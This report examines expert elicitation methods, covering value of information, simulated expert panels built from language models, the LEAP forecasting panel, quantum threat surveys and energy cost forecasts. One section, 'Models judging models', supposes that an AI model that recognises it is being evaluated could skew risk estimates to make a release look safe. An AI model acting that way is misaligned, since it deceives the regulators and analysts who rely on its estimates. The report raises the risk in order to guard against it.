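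Asking about fewer conditions is a safer way to save. Organisers could ask about the first, third and fifth levels of AI ability and interpolate the others, which removes 40% of the questions. The human panel's estimates of total risk rose steadily from level to level, so interpolation would probably have lost little there. But it would miss a sudden jump, such as one caused by an ability that makes a previously impossible stage easy.

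An expert can review a draft estimate much faster than they can produce one. Murray and colleagues tested whether reviewers pay attention by secretly falsifying three of twelve probabilities, and their supporting reasons, before sending them to a security expert. The expert objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test covered only one expert and three deliberate errors. A reviewer may also accept a plausible figure that they would never have chosen.

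These savings also multiply. Five experts answering questions about four factors at three levels over two rounds would give 120 answers. At ten minutes each, those answers would take 20 hours instead of 150.

### Asking first about what could change the decision

One way to choose which four of ten factors to keep is to compare their value of information, the average amount that a decision-maker would gain by learning each one before choosing what to do. This value is zero if no answer would change the decision.

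The regulator in the earlier example must choose between doing nothing about a possible $10 billion cyberattack, requiring safeguards and banning the AI model. Suppose the three experts' estimates of the yearly chance of an attack, 1%, 5% and 30%, are equally likely to be right. With the same policy costs as before, doing nothing costs an average of $1.2 billion a year and requiring safeguards costs $440 million, so the regulator requires safeguards. If the regulator could learn the true chance first, it would do nothing at 1% and require safeguards at 5% or 30%, at an average cost of $400 million a year. Learning the true chance is therefore worth $40 million a year.

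The table repeats the calculation for two other quantities, holding the chance of an attack at 5%.

| Quantity | Equally likely values | Best policy at each value | Value of learning it, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of an attack | 1%, 5%, 30% | Do nothing, safeguards, safeguards | $40 million |
| Damage from an attack | $6 billion, $14 billion | Safeguards, safeguards | $0 |
| Share of attacks that safeguards prevent | 20%, 90% | Do nothing, safeguards | $50 million |

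The damage could be more than twice as high at the top of its range as at the bottom, but safeguards are the best policy at both ends, so the regulator has no reason to spend experts' time narrowing that range. The most valuable question is how well safeguards work. The cyber project left it out because it assumed attackers have unrestricted access to the AI system's abilities. That assumption is reasonable for measuring how dangerous an AI system could be, but a regulator deciding about safeguards would need to ask different questions.

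Judging by these sums, money is seldom the main limit on such studies. The values are upper limits because no panel can reveal the true chance, but a $45,000 elicitation would pay for itself if it captured about a thousandth of the $40 million. Persuading enough qualified people to take part would be harder than finding the money.

Analysts need rough ranges for every factor before they can do this calculation. One or two people can supply these in an afternoon, and the panel can then concentrate on the factors that matter. Murray and colleagues similarly suggest using the simulation to find the factors whose uncertainty most raises the upper estimates of risk. Jackson and colleagues point out that errors in a factor matter less if large changes in it barely affect the result. In the cyber project, however, the four main factors contributed about equally to the uncertainty, so this test gave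 no obvious reason to drop any of them. The test also doesn't show whether a factor could change the decision. In the regulator's case, the damage from an attack would look important because it has a large effect on expected losses, even though it never changes the best policy.

### Language models as panellists

A far more drastic way to save is to replace the experts with language models. Lorenz and Fritz automate the whole Delphi procedure. They give a language model the evidence, the question and a persona, such as a threat analyst or a compliance officer, and ask for an estimate, a plausible range and reasons. Five personas answer separately. The same model, as mediator, then writes an anonymous summary, and each persona revises its answer. The panel's estimate is the mean or median of the final answers.

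Repeating the SaferAI panel's 50 estimates this way, over two rounds, took about 11 minutes. It cost $11 with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and $76 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. Newer models have since replaced both.

In *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, Ross and Ross (2026) had one language model play five experts discussing Germany's energy transition up to 2050. The simulated panel chose 15 factors, such as the strictness of climate policy and the pace of building power lines, and gave each three possible states. It then produced 1,890 scores for how much each state of one factor helps or hinders each state of another. Human panels have to keep their lists of factors short because people tire. However, Ross and Ross report no comparison with a human panel, so their results show that the method is feasible but not that the scores are good.

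Lorenz and Fritz did test their panels, but because nobody can look up the true chance that a given attack succeeds, they first used a similar task with answers they could check. They took published tables of AI agents' results on three security benchmarks, hid one result at a time, and asked the panel to estimate it from the rest. For the two models above, estimated and actual success rates had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.98, and the typical error was 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points. Guessing the average of the other results gave errors of 12 to 20 points. Most of the accuracy disappeared when Lorenz and Fritz also hid the names of the agents and benchmarks, so the estimates depended on relevant knowledge.

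This test is fairly easy, because a panel that knows one agent is newer than another can place it sensibly in a table of scores. That skill may not extend to judging how many criminals would use the agent. Even on this test, the simulated experts' plausible ranges were too narrow, containing the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark.

### Where simulated and human panels disagree

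Lorenz and Fritz also repeated three human studies. In one, an earlier study of AI-assisted malware, two groups of human experts differed from each other by an average of 16.6 percentage points. The GPT-5.1 panel differed from one of the groups by only 5 points.

On the SaferAI questions, the simulated panels agreed well with people about probabilities but not about numbers of attacks. These are the medians for the most capable AI system in the study:

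| Estimator | Attackers | Attempts per attacker per year | Attempts in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline without AI | 10 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Human experts | 30 | 400 | 12,000 |
| GPT-5.1 panel | 27 | 310 | 8,370 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 panel | 175 | 900 | 157,500 |

The Opus panel's total is about 13 times as high as the human experts', though both totals are rough because they come from multiplying medians. The written reasons don't explain the gap, since both simulated panels mentioned the same obstacles for attackers, such as policing and limited criminal infrastructure.

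SaferAI and colleagues had run their own comparison for *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, using five personas on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and found a gap in the opposite direction. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities were often lower, by up to 70%. In some cases, the increase in total risk based on human estimates was more than ten times the increase based on simulated ones. Since simulated experts supplied the estimates for the other eight scenarios, the estimated risk in those may be far too low.

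Some of the simulated answers were also illogical. The language model sometimes estimated that an AI system able to solve a harder task would help attackers less than one limited to easier tasks. In two scenarios, the expected damage fell below the baseline when attackers gained access to AI. The researchers trace this partly to reasons the model gave, such as AI tools slowing down skilled attackers, and partly to the shape of its ranges. Suppose the baseline loss is usually $10 million but has a 10% chance of being $200 million, for an average of $29 million. If a simulated expert raises the usual loss to $12 million but gives a narrow, symmetrical range around it, the average falls by more than half even though the usual loss has risen.

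### Five personas are not five experts

The most serious weakness of these panels is that their members make similar errors. On the SaferAI questions, Lorenz and Fritz found that first-round estimates differed by 2.4 percentage points between two personas on the same model, and by 4.8 between two models running the same persona. After the mediator's summary, the gap between personas fell to 0.5 points, but the gap between models fell only to 4.4. If the correlation between personas' errors were 0.9, five personas would provide as much information as 1.1 independent experts, and adding more would barely help.

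Using models from several developers helps, though perhaps not much. Guo (2026), in *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, asked four leading models from different companies to forecast all 104 matches of the tournament. They chose the same most likely result in 92% of matches, and none was more accurate than the betting market. The 92% agreement overstates how much their errors overlap, because any sensible forecaster usually picks the favourite. Still, the models clearly were not four independent sources.

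Simulated experts can also defer to the group, as people do. The SaferAI question about ransom payments asked for the average payment among victims who pay, and gave two background figures, a 30% chance that a victim pays and an average payment of $550,000 among those who do. Four of the five personas on each model multiplied the two figures and started from $165,000. The one Opus persona that read the question correctly began at $575,000, saw that it was an outlier, and moved to $275,000. The equivalent GPT-5.1 persona kept its answer and explained that the others seemed to be mixing two quantities. Lorenz and Fritz therefore regard the spread of first-round answers, and the disagreement between different models, as better signs of uncertainty than the final spread.

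When Lorenz and Fritz stated the question explicitly, every persona began within 6% of $550,000. The human panel had understood the question as intended, so its answers would not have revealed the ambiguity, but another panel could easily have misread it. Finding such an ambiguity for a few dollars, before any expert sees the questionnaire, may be the safest current use of simulated panels.

### How well language models forecast

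Putting language models on panels makes little sense unless they forecast reasonably well, but they have improved very quickly. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that professional forecasters beat the bots on Metaculus in each of the four quarters up to mid-2025, by the widest margin in the last. In February 2026, Metaculus (2026) still had its professionals ahead and projected that AI would pass them by mid-2027. But in September an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, the platform's seasonal tournament, and other AI systems came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

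ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters. Its questions come partly from prediction markets and partly from databases on subjects such as share prices and armed conflicts, according to Epoch AI. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the best systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the superforecasters had answered their questions in 2024 and had not competed since. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the result, but the objection is fair. The institute planned a new human round for the autumn. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on ordinary forecasting questions.

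Elicitation mostly uses different kinds of question from ForecastBench. A risk model needs whole distributions, but ForecastBench has consisted entirely of yes-or-no questions, as Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out. The cyber project's questions were also conditional, since each assumed a certain level of AI ability. Astral Codex Ten reports that when the institute tested conditional questions, about a year before the article appeared, the AI systems of the time did significantly worse on them. The researchers it spoke to expected gradual improvement and thought that AI was still behind the best superforecasters on such questions.

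On market questions, ForecastBench also gives AI forecasters the current market price. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated that none of the 527 forecasters, human or machine, that ForecastBench had tested by August had reliably beaten that price, so a forecaster who copies it will score well. Risk panels can't have this help, because no market sets a price for quantities such as the number of criminals who will use next year's AI models.

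### Answers in the training data

A language model may do well on an old question because the answer was in its training data. Telling it to ignore what it knows does not solve the problem. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) cites an experiment in which language models instructed to forget recent events did not behave like models that had never been trained on them. For this reason, *AI forecasting in 2026* cautions against trusting claims of superhuman accuracy that rest on questions whose answers were already public.

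Lorenz and Fritz checked for memorization in the benchmark they were most worried about, because an early version came out before the two models' training data ended. When they asked the models to recall each agent's score without seeing the rest of the table, the errors were 18.9 and 13.4 percentage points, about three to four times as large as in the real test, so memory alone can't explain the good results. They could not rule out memorization for the third human study, on melting ice sheets, because that study came out in 2019.

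A simulated panel cannot have memorised the true answer to a question about AI risk, but it may have memorised published opinions. If it puts the chance of catastrophe at 5%, it may be repeating a well-known survey of researchers. In that case, an analyst who treats the panel as independent support for the survey would be counting the same opinions twice.

This also makes simulated panels hard to validate. A fair comparison needs a human study published after the model's training cutoff that includes each expert's answers, preferably with reasons. Lorenz and Fritz found only two such studies in cybersecurity, both by SaferAI and its collaborators. Both will be in newer models' training data, so each new generation of models must be tested against new human panels. Even then, agreement with human experts proves little, because two groups of them can differ by 16.6 points.

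### Models judging models

Jackson and colleagues also object that the AI system estimating the risk may be much the same as the one that poses it. If the system misjudges its own abilities, its estimate will be distorted. As models get better at recognising when someone is evaluating them, they could also give answers that serve some other aim, such as making a release look safe. The comparisons so far show no consistent tendency to understate danger. The Opus panel gave far higher estimates than the human experts and the Sonnet panel gave lower ones, although both models come from Anthropic. This difference also shows how much an estimate can depend on the choice of model.

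Organisers can reduce the danger by using models from competing developers, leaving the name of the assessed system out of the questions and publishing every panel's answers separately. Jackson and colleagues expect officials to trust simulated experts less than human ones anyway, even when the simulated ones are more accurate. A regulator who bans a product must be able to defend the evidence in public, and a company's lawyers could easily challenge evidence from simulated experts.

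### Dividing the questions between people and models

With a limited budget, organisers can use simulated panels to decide where human experts are most needed. In the cyber project's human scenario, several language models could first answer all 50 questions, which would expose unclear wording and supply rough ranges for a value-of-information calculation. If the calculation picked out three factors, the nine human experts would estimate those at all five levels and answer five questions chosen at random from the remaining 35. Over two rounds, they would give 360 answers instead of 900, and the 360 would take about 60 hours of their time in total.

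The random questions test the models on answers that the organisers would otherwise accept unchecked. If the experts and the models differ on them by more than the experts differ from one another, the organisers should not rely on the models for the other 30. Five questions can reveal a gap as large as the one over the number of attackers but would probably miss a small bias. The experts should give their first answers before they see the models' estimates, because otherwise the check would mostly measure how persuasive the models were.

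## Repeating an elicitation as the technology changes

A panel's answers describe what its members thought when they answered, and progress in AI can make them out of date almost immediately. In summer 2025, the expert panel LEAP forecast the best score AI would reach by the end of the year on FrontierMath, a benchmark of mathematics problems that typically take specialists hours or days. The organisers, Murphy and colleagues, told panellists that the best score so far was 19%, and the median expert forecast was 31%. By August a Google model had scored 29%.

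An elicitation can also become outdated because an assumption fails, for example when a new government cancels the research budget that experts were told to expect. The measure can also stop being useful, as a benchmark does once AI systems solve nearly all of it. Sarma and colleagues warn that if transformative AI arrives in the late 2020s, yearly assessments will be too slow to inform decisions.

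### The same panel, a new panel or an indicator

Analysts who return to the same people can subtract each person's old answer from the new one. This makes a change in opinion much easier to detect. Suppose answers have variance σ² within a panel of n people, and ρ is the correlation between a person's answers in the two rounds. The variance of the measured change in the average is

same people: 2σ²(1 − ρ)/n

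new people each time: 2σ²/n

If ρ is 0.8, two new panels would each need five times as many people as a returning panel to measure the change equally well. But returning panels lose members. The number of experts who completed LEAP's survey fell by 23% between the first and second rounds, and by another 4% in the third. Those who stay may also defend their earlier answers, or gradually become unlike other experts because they think about forecasts every month.

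A new panel avoids these problems and reflects the field as it is now, but its answers may differ only because different people replied. AI Impacts contacts a new set of recently published researchers for each of its surveys. The median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2042 in the December 2024 survey. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the organisers think the latest sample probably under-represents researchers at leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the conferences from which the survey recruits. That change in the sample could move the median date even if no individual had changed their mind.

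The third option is to tie the estimates to something that people measure regularly. For the cyberattack models, for example, experts give a probability at each level of AI ability. When a new AI model comes out, the analyst looks up its level and reads off the new estimate the same day. But the experts' estimates for each level can also become outdated. If software companies start using AI to find and fix flaws, an AI model at a given level will help attackers less than it did when the experts answered.

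An indicator can also show when to call the panel back. Sarma and colleagues recommend setting concrete triggers in advance, such as AI systems independently completing software projects that take several weeks, or automating more than half of AI research. Until the next trigger, the analyst can rely on the indicator.

### How LEAP works

LEAP surveys the same panel each time. Murphy and colleagues plan a survey roughly every month for at least three years, and the tenth closed in July 2026. The panel has 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. The experts include 12 people from Time magazine's lists of the most influential people in AI and 76 computer scientists, 41 of whom are professors.

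Each survey has five or six questions. Depending on the question, panellists give a probability, a single estimate, or their 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, and they explain their answers in writing. They answer alone, without debate, but can see the group's results once the organisers publish them. Experts earn $2,000 for a full year, superforecasters $1,000, and members of the public $8 a survey. There are also prizes for accurate forecasts and good explanations.

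The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public responded to the second survey. At those rates, paying the participants in a survey of this size would cost about $59,000, or about $710,000 for twelve such surveys, before prizes and staff. That is expensive for a questionnaire, but small compared with the money at stake in many of the decisions it might inform.

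These are some of the median expert's forecasts:

| Question | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Share of US work hours assisted by generative AI | 18% in 2030 |
| Share of US electricity used for AI | 7% in 2030, 12% in 2040 |
| Share of US ride-hailing trips in driverless cars | 7% in 2027, 20% in 2030 |
| Growth in US white-collar jobs from 2025 to the end of 2030 | 2% |
| An AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage | 62% by 2050 |
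| The US, UK or EU restricts the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds | 50% by 2030 |
| An AI catastrophe kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years | by 2100, 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid |

The experts disagreed widely, which the median does not show. Across the questions that asked for percentiles, about half the total variation came from differences between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. A quarter of the experts said drugs discovered with AI would account for at least 50% of sales of newly approved drugs in 2040, and another quarter said 10% or less.

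LEAP's experts also gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Because these dates assume that the panel does agree before 2100, the overall chance of agreement by 2050 is only 40% (80% × 50%). It reaches 50% in about 2057.

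In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 50% chance that a major government would restrict an AI release by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. The institute did not count this because the question was worded to cover only a model's initial release, and these models were already on sale. Someone who wanted to know whether governments would intervene might reasonably think that one had.

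### How LEAP's answers have moved

The first question LEAP repeated was about AI's overall effect on society by 2040. Panellists divided 100% among levels on a scale of technologies, with credit cards at level 7 ("technology of the decade"), electricity at level 8 ("technology of the century") and agriculture at level 9 ("technology of the millennium"). They first answered in summer 2025 and again in April and May 2026.

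The experts' average probability of level 8 or above rose from 63% to 70%, and of level 9 or above from 32% to 35%. Some of this rise could be due to differences in who took part, so the Forecasting Research Institute also compared the answers of people who had responded both times, including 264 experts and superforecasters.

| Group | Average level, summer 2025 | Average level, spring 2026 | Change |
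|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The superforecasters moved about twice as far as the experts and closed roughly half the gap between them. The share of experts who thought level 8 was the most likely outcome rose from 38% to 53%.

Most people (74%) stayed within one level of their earlier answer, while 15% rose by more than a level and 11% fell by more than a level, so the large moves mostly cancelled out. Some of the people who made large moves may have changed their minds for good reasons, but others may have just read the scale differently. Nobody will know AI's effect by 2040 for many years, so it is too early to tell whether the rise made the panel more accurate.

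### Mathematics moved faster than the panel expected

LEAP's mathematics questions give a better test because their outcomes are now known. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the best FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40.7%. LEAP's median expert had forecast 31%, with a 25% chance of a score above about 41%, so the result was near the 75th percentile of the forecast. The median forecast in a separate survey was 40%, almost exactly right.

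The later forecasts look much worse. LEAP's median expert expected AI to score 55% on FrontierMath's first three tiers by the end of 2027 and 75% by the end of 2030. Only 23% of the experts expected a score of 90% or more by 2030. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the revised fourth tier, which is harder than the other three. Panellists who doubted rapid progress had pointed out that AI was solving less than 10% of the fourth tier.

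The panel also estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem. The median expert gave 10% by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also made with AI, followed in November.

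One surprise doesn't show that a 10% forecast was bad. The middle half of the experts gave between 3% and 20%, and a tenth gave about 45% or more. Their written reasons are more informative. Many of the more confident experts cited a January 2025 statement by the head of Google DeepMind that the company was close to solving one of the problems, perhaps within a year and a half. Less confident experts tended to ignore it or dismiss it as company talk, and one cited the president of the institute that awards the prizes, who had said that AI was very far from contributing anything serious. The DeepMind forecast was far closer than the president's, though it was about two months early and named the wrong company.

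Some panellists gave low probabilities for another reason. The prize rules require at least two years between a solution's publication and the award, so they thought a prize before 2028 was almost impossible. If the question requires an award, the Navier–Stokes proof can't count by the end of 2027. If it requires only a correct proof, these panellists were forecasting a different event from the rest of the panel.

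The panel was also too cautious about software, where progress nearly reached its median forecast for the end of 2026 in May. The three misses share a cause, so they are not independent evidence, but they fit a wider pattern. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, and AI experts less.

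It is not yet clear whether the panel's members will learn from this. Murphy and colleagues planned to repeat questions from the second year onwards, such as the one about the Millennium Prize. Asking that question again for 2030 would be of little use now, but new answers about drugs, jobs and electricity would show whether the experts treat the advance in mathematics as a sign of faster progress in general or as a special case.

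### When a quantum computer could break RSA

Quantum computing has a longer-running survey about a single event. RSA is an encryption method that protects much of the world's internet traffic, and its security depends on how hard it is to find the prime factors of a very large number. A large enough quantum computer could factor the 617-digit number used in a 2048-bit RSA key, but existing ones are far too small and make too many errors. Organisations need to know roughly when quantum computers will be able to do this, because replacing encryption takes years and spies can store encrypted messages now to read later.

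Every year since 2019, Michele Mosca and Marco Piani have asked quantum computing specialists how likely it is that, in the next 5, 10, 15, 20 and 30 years, a quantum computer will be able to break a 2048-bit RSA key within 24 hours. The question easily passes the clarity test. The Global Risk Institute in Canada publishes the results in the *Quantum Threat Timeline* reports. The panel had 22 members in 2019, 44 in 2020 and 32 in 2024.

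Panellists choose from seven bands, from "extremely unlikely" (below 1%) to "extremely likely" (above 99%). Mosca and Piani then calculate two averages, one using the low end of each chosen band and the other the high end. The results for the next ten years were:

| Edition | Using the low end of each band | Using the high end of each band |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 17% | 31% |
| 2024 | 19% | 34% |
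| 2025 | 28% | 49% |

The range from 28% to 49% exists because the bands are wide. Unlike a confidence interval, it would remain however many experts answered. If the experts had given exact percentages, their answers would produce a single average and a measure of how much they disagreed.

Part of the rise occurs because the ten-year window ends a year later in each edition. "The next ten years" ended in 2034 for the 2024 edition and in 2035 for the 2025 edition, so an expert whose views had not changed should have given a higher probability the second time. The 2025 answers gave 51% to 70% for the next 15 years, about 22 percentage points more than for the next ten, which suggests that each extra year adds four to five points. That accounts for roughly half of the nine-point rise in the low average between 2024 and 2025, and about a quarter of the 15-point rise in the high one. The smaller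 rises from 2023 to 2024, of two and three points, may be less than the later end date alone would produce. If so, the panel's expected date had moved slightly later, even though its concern appeared to be growing.

### A sharp fall in the hardware needed

The 2025 edition was also the first since Craig Gidney, a researcher at Google, lowered the estimated number of qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, needed to factor a 2048-bit number. In 2019 Gidney and Martin Ekerå had estimated that this would take 20 million qubits running for eight hours. Gidney (2025), in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits*, reduced the estimate to under a million qubits running for less than a week.

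Both estimates assume the same hardware, in which about one operation in a thousand goes wrong, so the saving comes from better methods. An approximate form of arithmetic needs fewer qubits, and a denser code stores idle qubits more compactly. A more efficient way of preparing the special states that the calculation consumes saves more space. The new method takes longer because it performs more operations and has fewer places in which to prepare those states.

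This makes the effect on the survey hard to work out. A machine that takes five days to break a key would be a disaster for a bank, but it would not meet Mosca and Piani's 24-hour limit. An expert who read the question strictly should have raised their probability by less than the twentyfold fall suggests, while one who answered the broader question of when RSA will be unsafe could have raised it a great deal. Hardware also improved over the same period, so the averages don't show how much of the rise was due to Gidney.

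A question tied to an indicator, such as machine size, would have been easier to update. Experts could estimate when a machine of each size will exist, and algorithm designers could estimate the size needed. Suppose the experts gave a 10% chance of 20 million good qubits by 2035 and a 25% chance of one million. When the requirement fell from 20 million to one million, the analyst could have raised the forecast from 10% to 25% without a new survey.

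### A forecast from hardware trends

In *Forecasting timelines of quantum computing*, Jaime Sevilla and Jess Riedel (2020) extrapolated from hardware data instead of asking a panel. They combined the number of qubits and the error rate of each quantum computer built by then into one index, roughly the number of reliable qubits it could provide, and assumed that exponential progress would continue. On what they called generally optimistic assumptions, they estimated a less than 5% chance that a superconducting machine able to factor a 2048-bit RSA number would exist before 2039.

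Mosca and Piani's 2025 panel gave 28% to 49% for a date four years earlier. The two forecasts can't both be well calibrated, but much of the gap arises because the amount of hardware needed has fallen since Sevilla and Riedel made their hardware projection. A twentyfold fall is equivalent to about 4.3 doublings in the number of qubits, which would bring the date forward by about six and a half years if the number doubled every 18 months. This calculation is rough because Sevilla and Riedel's index also depends on error rates. They also modelled only superconducting machines, while the panel could consider every type.

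I would not rely on the trend forecast or the panel alone. Anyone can check the forecast's assumptions and replace the old requirement with the new one. The panel can consider unpublished results and rival designs with little history, but press releases may also influence its members, and many of them work for organisations that benefit when people expect quantum computers soon.

### Telling learning from a changed panel

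When a survey's average moves, analysts first need to separate changes of mind from changes of membership. If they keep a record of who answered each time, they can do this exactly. Let S₁ and S₂ be the average answers, in the two rounds, of the people who took part in both. Let L₁ be the first-round average of those who left, who made up a share l of that round, and N₂ the second-round average of the newcomers, who make up a share n of the second. Then

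total change = (S₂ − S₁) + n(N₂ − S₂) − l(L₁ − S₁)

A panel's average could rise from 19% to 28%, as the low average in the quantum survey did, mostly because its membership changed. In an invented example, a quarter of the first panel leaves, and newcomers make up a quarter of the second. The people who stay move from 22% to 24%, those who leave had said 10%, and the newcomers say 40%. Of the nine-point rise, two points come from people changing their estimates, four from the newcomers and three from the departures, so a headline saying that experts had become much more worried would be mostly wrong.

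When organisers change a question's wording, they can measure the effect by giving the old version to a random half of the panel and the new version to the other half, then comparing the answers. They can test changes to background figures the same way. Murphy and colleagues told panellists that generative AI assisted 2% of US work hours, but a later version of the source implied about 4.1%. If they repeat the question with the higher figure, forecasts may rise just because people start from a higher number. LEAP uses fixed calendar years, which avoids the shift in the period covered by "the next ten years" each time a question is repeated.

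The effect of mood is harder to detect. Organisers can ask a small random group the same question again after two weeks to see how much answers vary when little has happened. They can also include a question on a subject with no relevant news, such as the cost of nuclear power in 2040. If forecasts for every technology become more optimistic at once, the cause is probably a general change in mood.

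The strongest test of whether a changed forecast reflects learning is to ask experts in advance how they would respond to particular news. Suppose an expert gives a 20% chance of some breakthrough by 2030, and says this would rise to 50% if AI passed a certain benchmark within a year and fall to 12% if it did not. These answers imply a 21% chance of passing, since 0.21 × 50% + 0.79 × 12% is about 20%. If AI passes and the expert then says 50%, they have updated as they said they would. An answer of 22% would suggest that they were holding on to their old view, and 90% that something other than the benchmark had changed their mind.

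Experts also should not be able to predict which way their forecasts will change. An expert who expects to give a higher probability next year already has a reason to give a higher one now. A single move towards earlier dates may be a sensible response to surprising news, but the median date in AI Impacts' surveys has moved earlier every time. This suggests that researchers have been slow to take account of new evidence, unless changes in who was surveyed explain the pattern. With a fixed panel, analysts could check whether the same individuals keep revising in the same direction, and ask them why.

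## How accurate energy technology elicitations have been

Some of the energy studies are now old enough to check. For example, analysts can compare the actual cost of solar modules in 2019 with the range an expert gave in 2010, and ask whether a trend line drawn in 2010 would have come closer. Most analysts draw that line using one of two rules.

### Two laws for extrapolating costs

Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed in 1936, is the formula behind learning rates and ties cost to experience:

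C = C₀ (x/x₀)ᵇ

Starting from C₀, the cost falls by the same percentage each time cumulative production, x, doubles.

Moore's law originally described computer chips. In its general form it ties cost to the calendar:

C = C₀ (1 − r)ᵗ

Here r is the share of the cost that disappears each year and t is the number of years.

Suppose a battery costs $100, its learning rate is 20% and cumulative production doubles every two years. After ten years and five doublings, Wright's law gives a cost of $33. Over that period the cost falls 10.6% a year, so Moore's law also gives $33. The laws disagree only when production growth changes. If subsidies make production double every year instead, Wright's law gives $11 after ten years, while Moore's law still gives $33.

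*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested these two laws and four others on 62 technologies by hindcasting, which means fitting a law to data up to some past year and comparing its forecasts for later years with what happened. Wright's law forecast best, but a real forecaster has to guess future production, which a hindcaster can look up. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that the errors of the two laws were highly correlated, so an analyst who gets the same answer from both learns little more than from using one.

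Either law gives a single line, and a comparison with experts needs a range. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, get one by treating Moore's law as a random walk with drift. Each year the logarithm of the cost moves by a steady amount plus a random shock. In the simplest version, where shocks in different years are independent, the variance of a forecast t years ahead is

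K² (t + t²/m)

where K is the typical size of a yearly shock and m is the number of past years used to estimate the drift. The first term adds up the shocks still to come. The second allows for having measured the drift wrongly, and it grows faster because a small mistake in the drift repeats every year.

If the battery's yearly shocks are about 10% and the analyst has 20 years of data, the 90% range is $76 to $106 after one year and $17 to $62 after ten. The width of the range depends on how often the technology has surprised people before, so nobody has to judge their own uncertainty.

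### Experts against four models

*Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) was the first systematic comparison of the two approaches. Two of the four researchers, Verdolini and Diaz Anadón, had spent years analysing elicitations, so the team was not made up of people promoting a model.

They gathered 25 sets of elicitation results from 2007 to 2016 and 25 sets of observed costs, covering 32 energy technologies. Only six technologies had both kinds of data: nuclear electricity, solar modules, onshore wind, offshore wind, and two kinds of electrolyser, which split water to make hydrogen. For these six, they made forecasts from various past years with four models, some based on production and some on time, and compared both the model forecasts and the expert forecasts with actual costs in 2019.

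The models forecast 2019 costs more accurately than the experts did. The models' ranges from the 5th to the 95th percentile were much more likely to contain the true cost, and their medians were closer to it for five of the six technologies. But both experts and models underestimated progress, with medians above the 2019 cost for five of the six.

CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* stresses that no forecast looked more than ten years ahead, that there were few technologies to compare, and that some of the elicitations included the observed value. It does not treat the result as evidence that models do better in most cases.

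A rough calculation supports their caution about the medians. If the two approaches were equally good and the six technologies were independent, each approach would have about an 11% chance of coming out ahead on at least five of them. The technologies are not independent, because the two electrolysers do the same job, the two kinds of wind power share much of their engineering, and the same climate policies helped most of the six. The result for the ranges is harder to dismiss, since it fits what Morgan and others have found about overconfidence across fields.

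The choice of technologies also matters, because a comparison needs cost data up to 2019 and so leaves out technologies that nobody built. For those, nobody could have drawn a trend line, and experts might have been much too optimistic without anyone noticing. Carbon capture, for which experts gave the widest ranges, is not among the six technologies compared.

Meng and colleagues also produced 2030 forecasts for ten technologies. The experts' ranges were again generally narrower than the models'. The models forecast lower costs than the experts did for more modular technologies, which factories can make in many identical units, and higher costs for less modular ones. In 2030, researchers will be able to score both sets of forecasts on more than six technologies.

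### Two surveys of wind experts

*Forecasting Wind Energy Costs and Cost Drivers* (Wiser, Jenni and colleagues, 2016) reports a 2015 survey of 163 wind power specialists. Each estimated the levelised cost of a typical wind project in later years, giving a median, a low case with a 10% chance that costs would be lower, and a high case with a 10% chance that they would be higher.

In *Are We Understating the Potential for (and Uncertainty in) Wind Energy*, Wiser, Seel and Paulos (2016) responded to the concern that people who work in wind may be too optimistic about it. For onshore wind, the experts' forecasts implied a learning rate of 14% to 18%, within the historical range of 10.5% to 18.6%. The forecasts were more optimistic than most of 26 other recent estimates, and those from a hand-picked group of 22 leading experts were more optimistic still.

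Five years later, *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* (Wiser, Rand and colleagues, 2021) compared the forecasts with what had happened by 2019 and found that the experts had been too pessimistic.

| Onshore wind | Fall in cost from 2014 |
|---|---|
| Median of other forecasts, by 2030 | 11% |
| All experts, median case, by 2030 | 24% |
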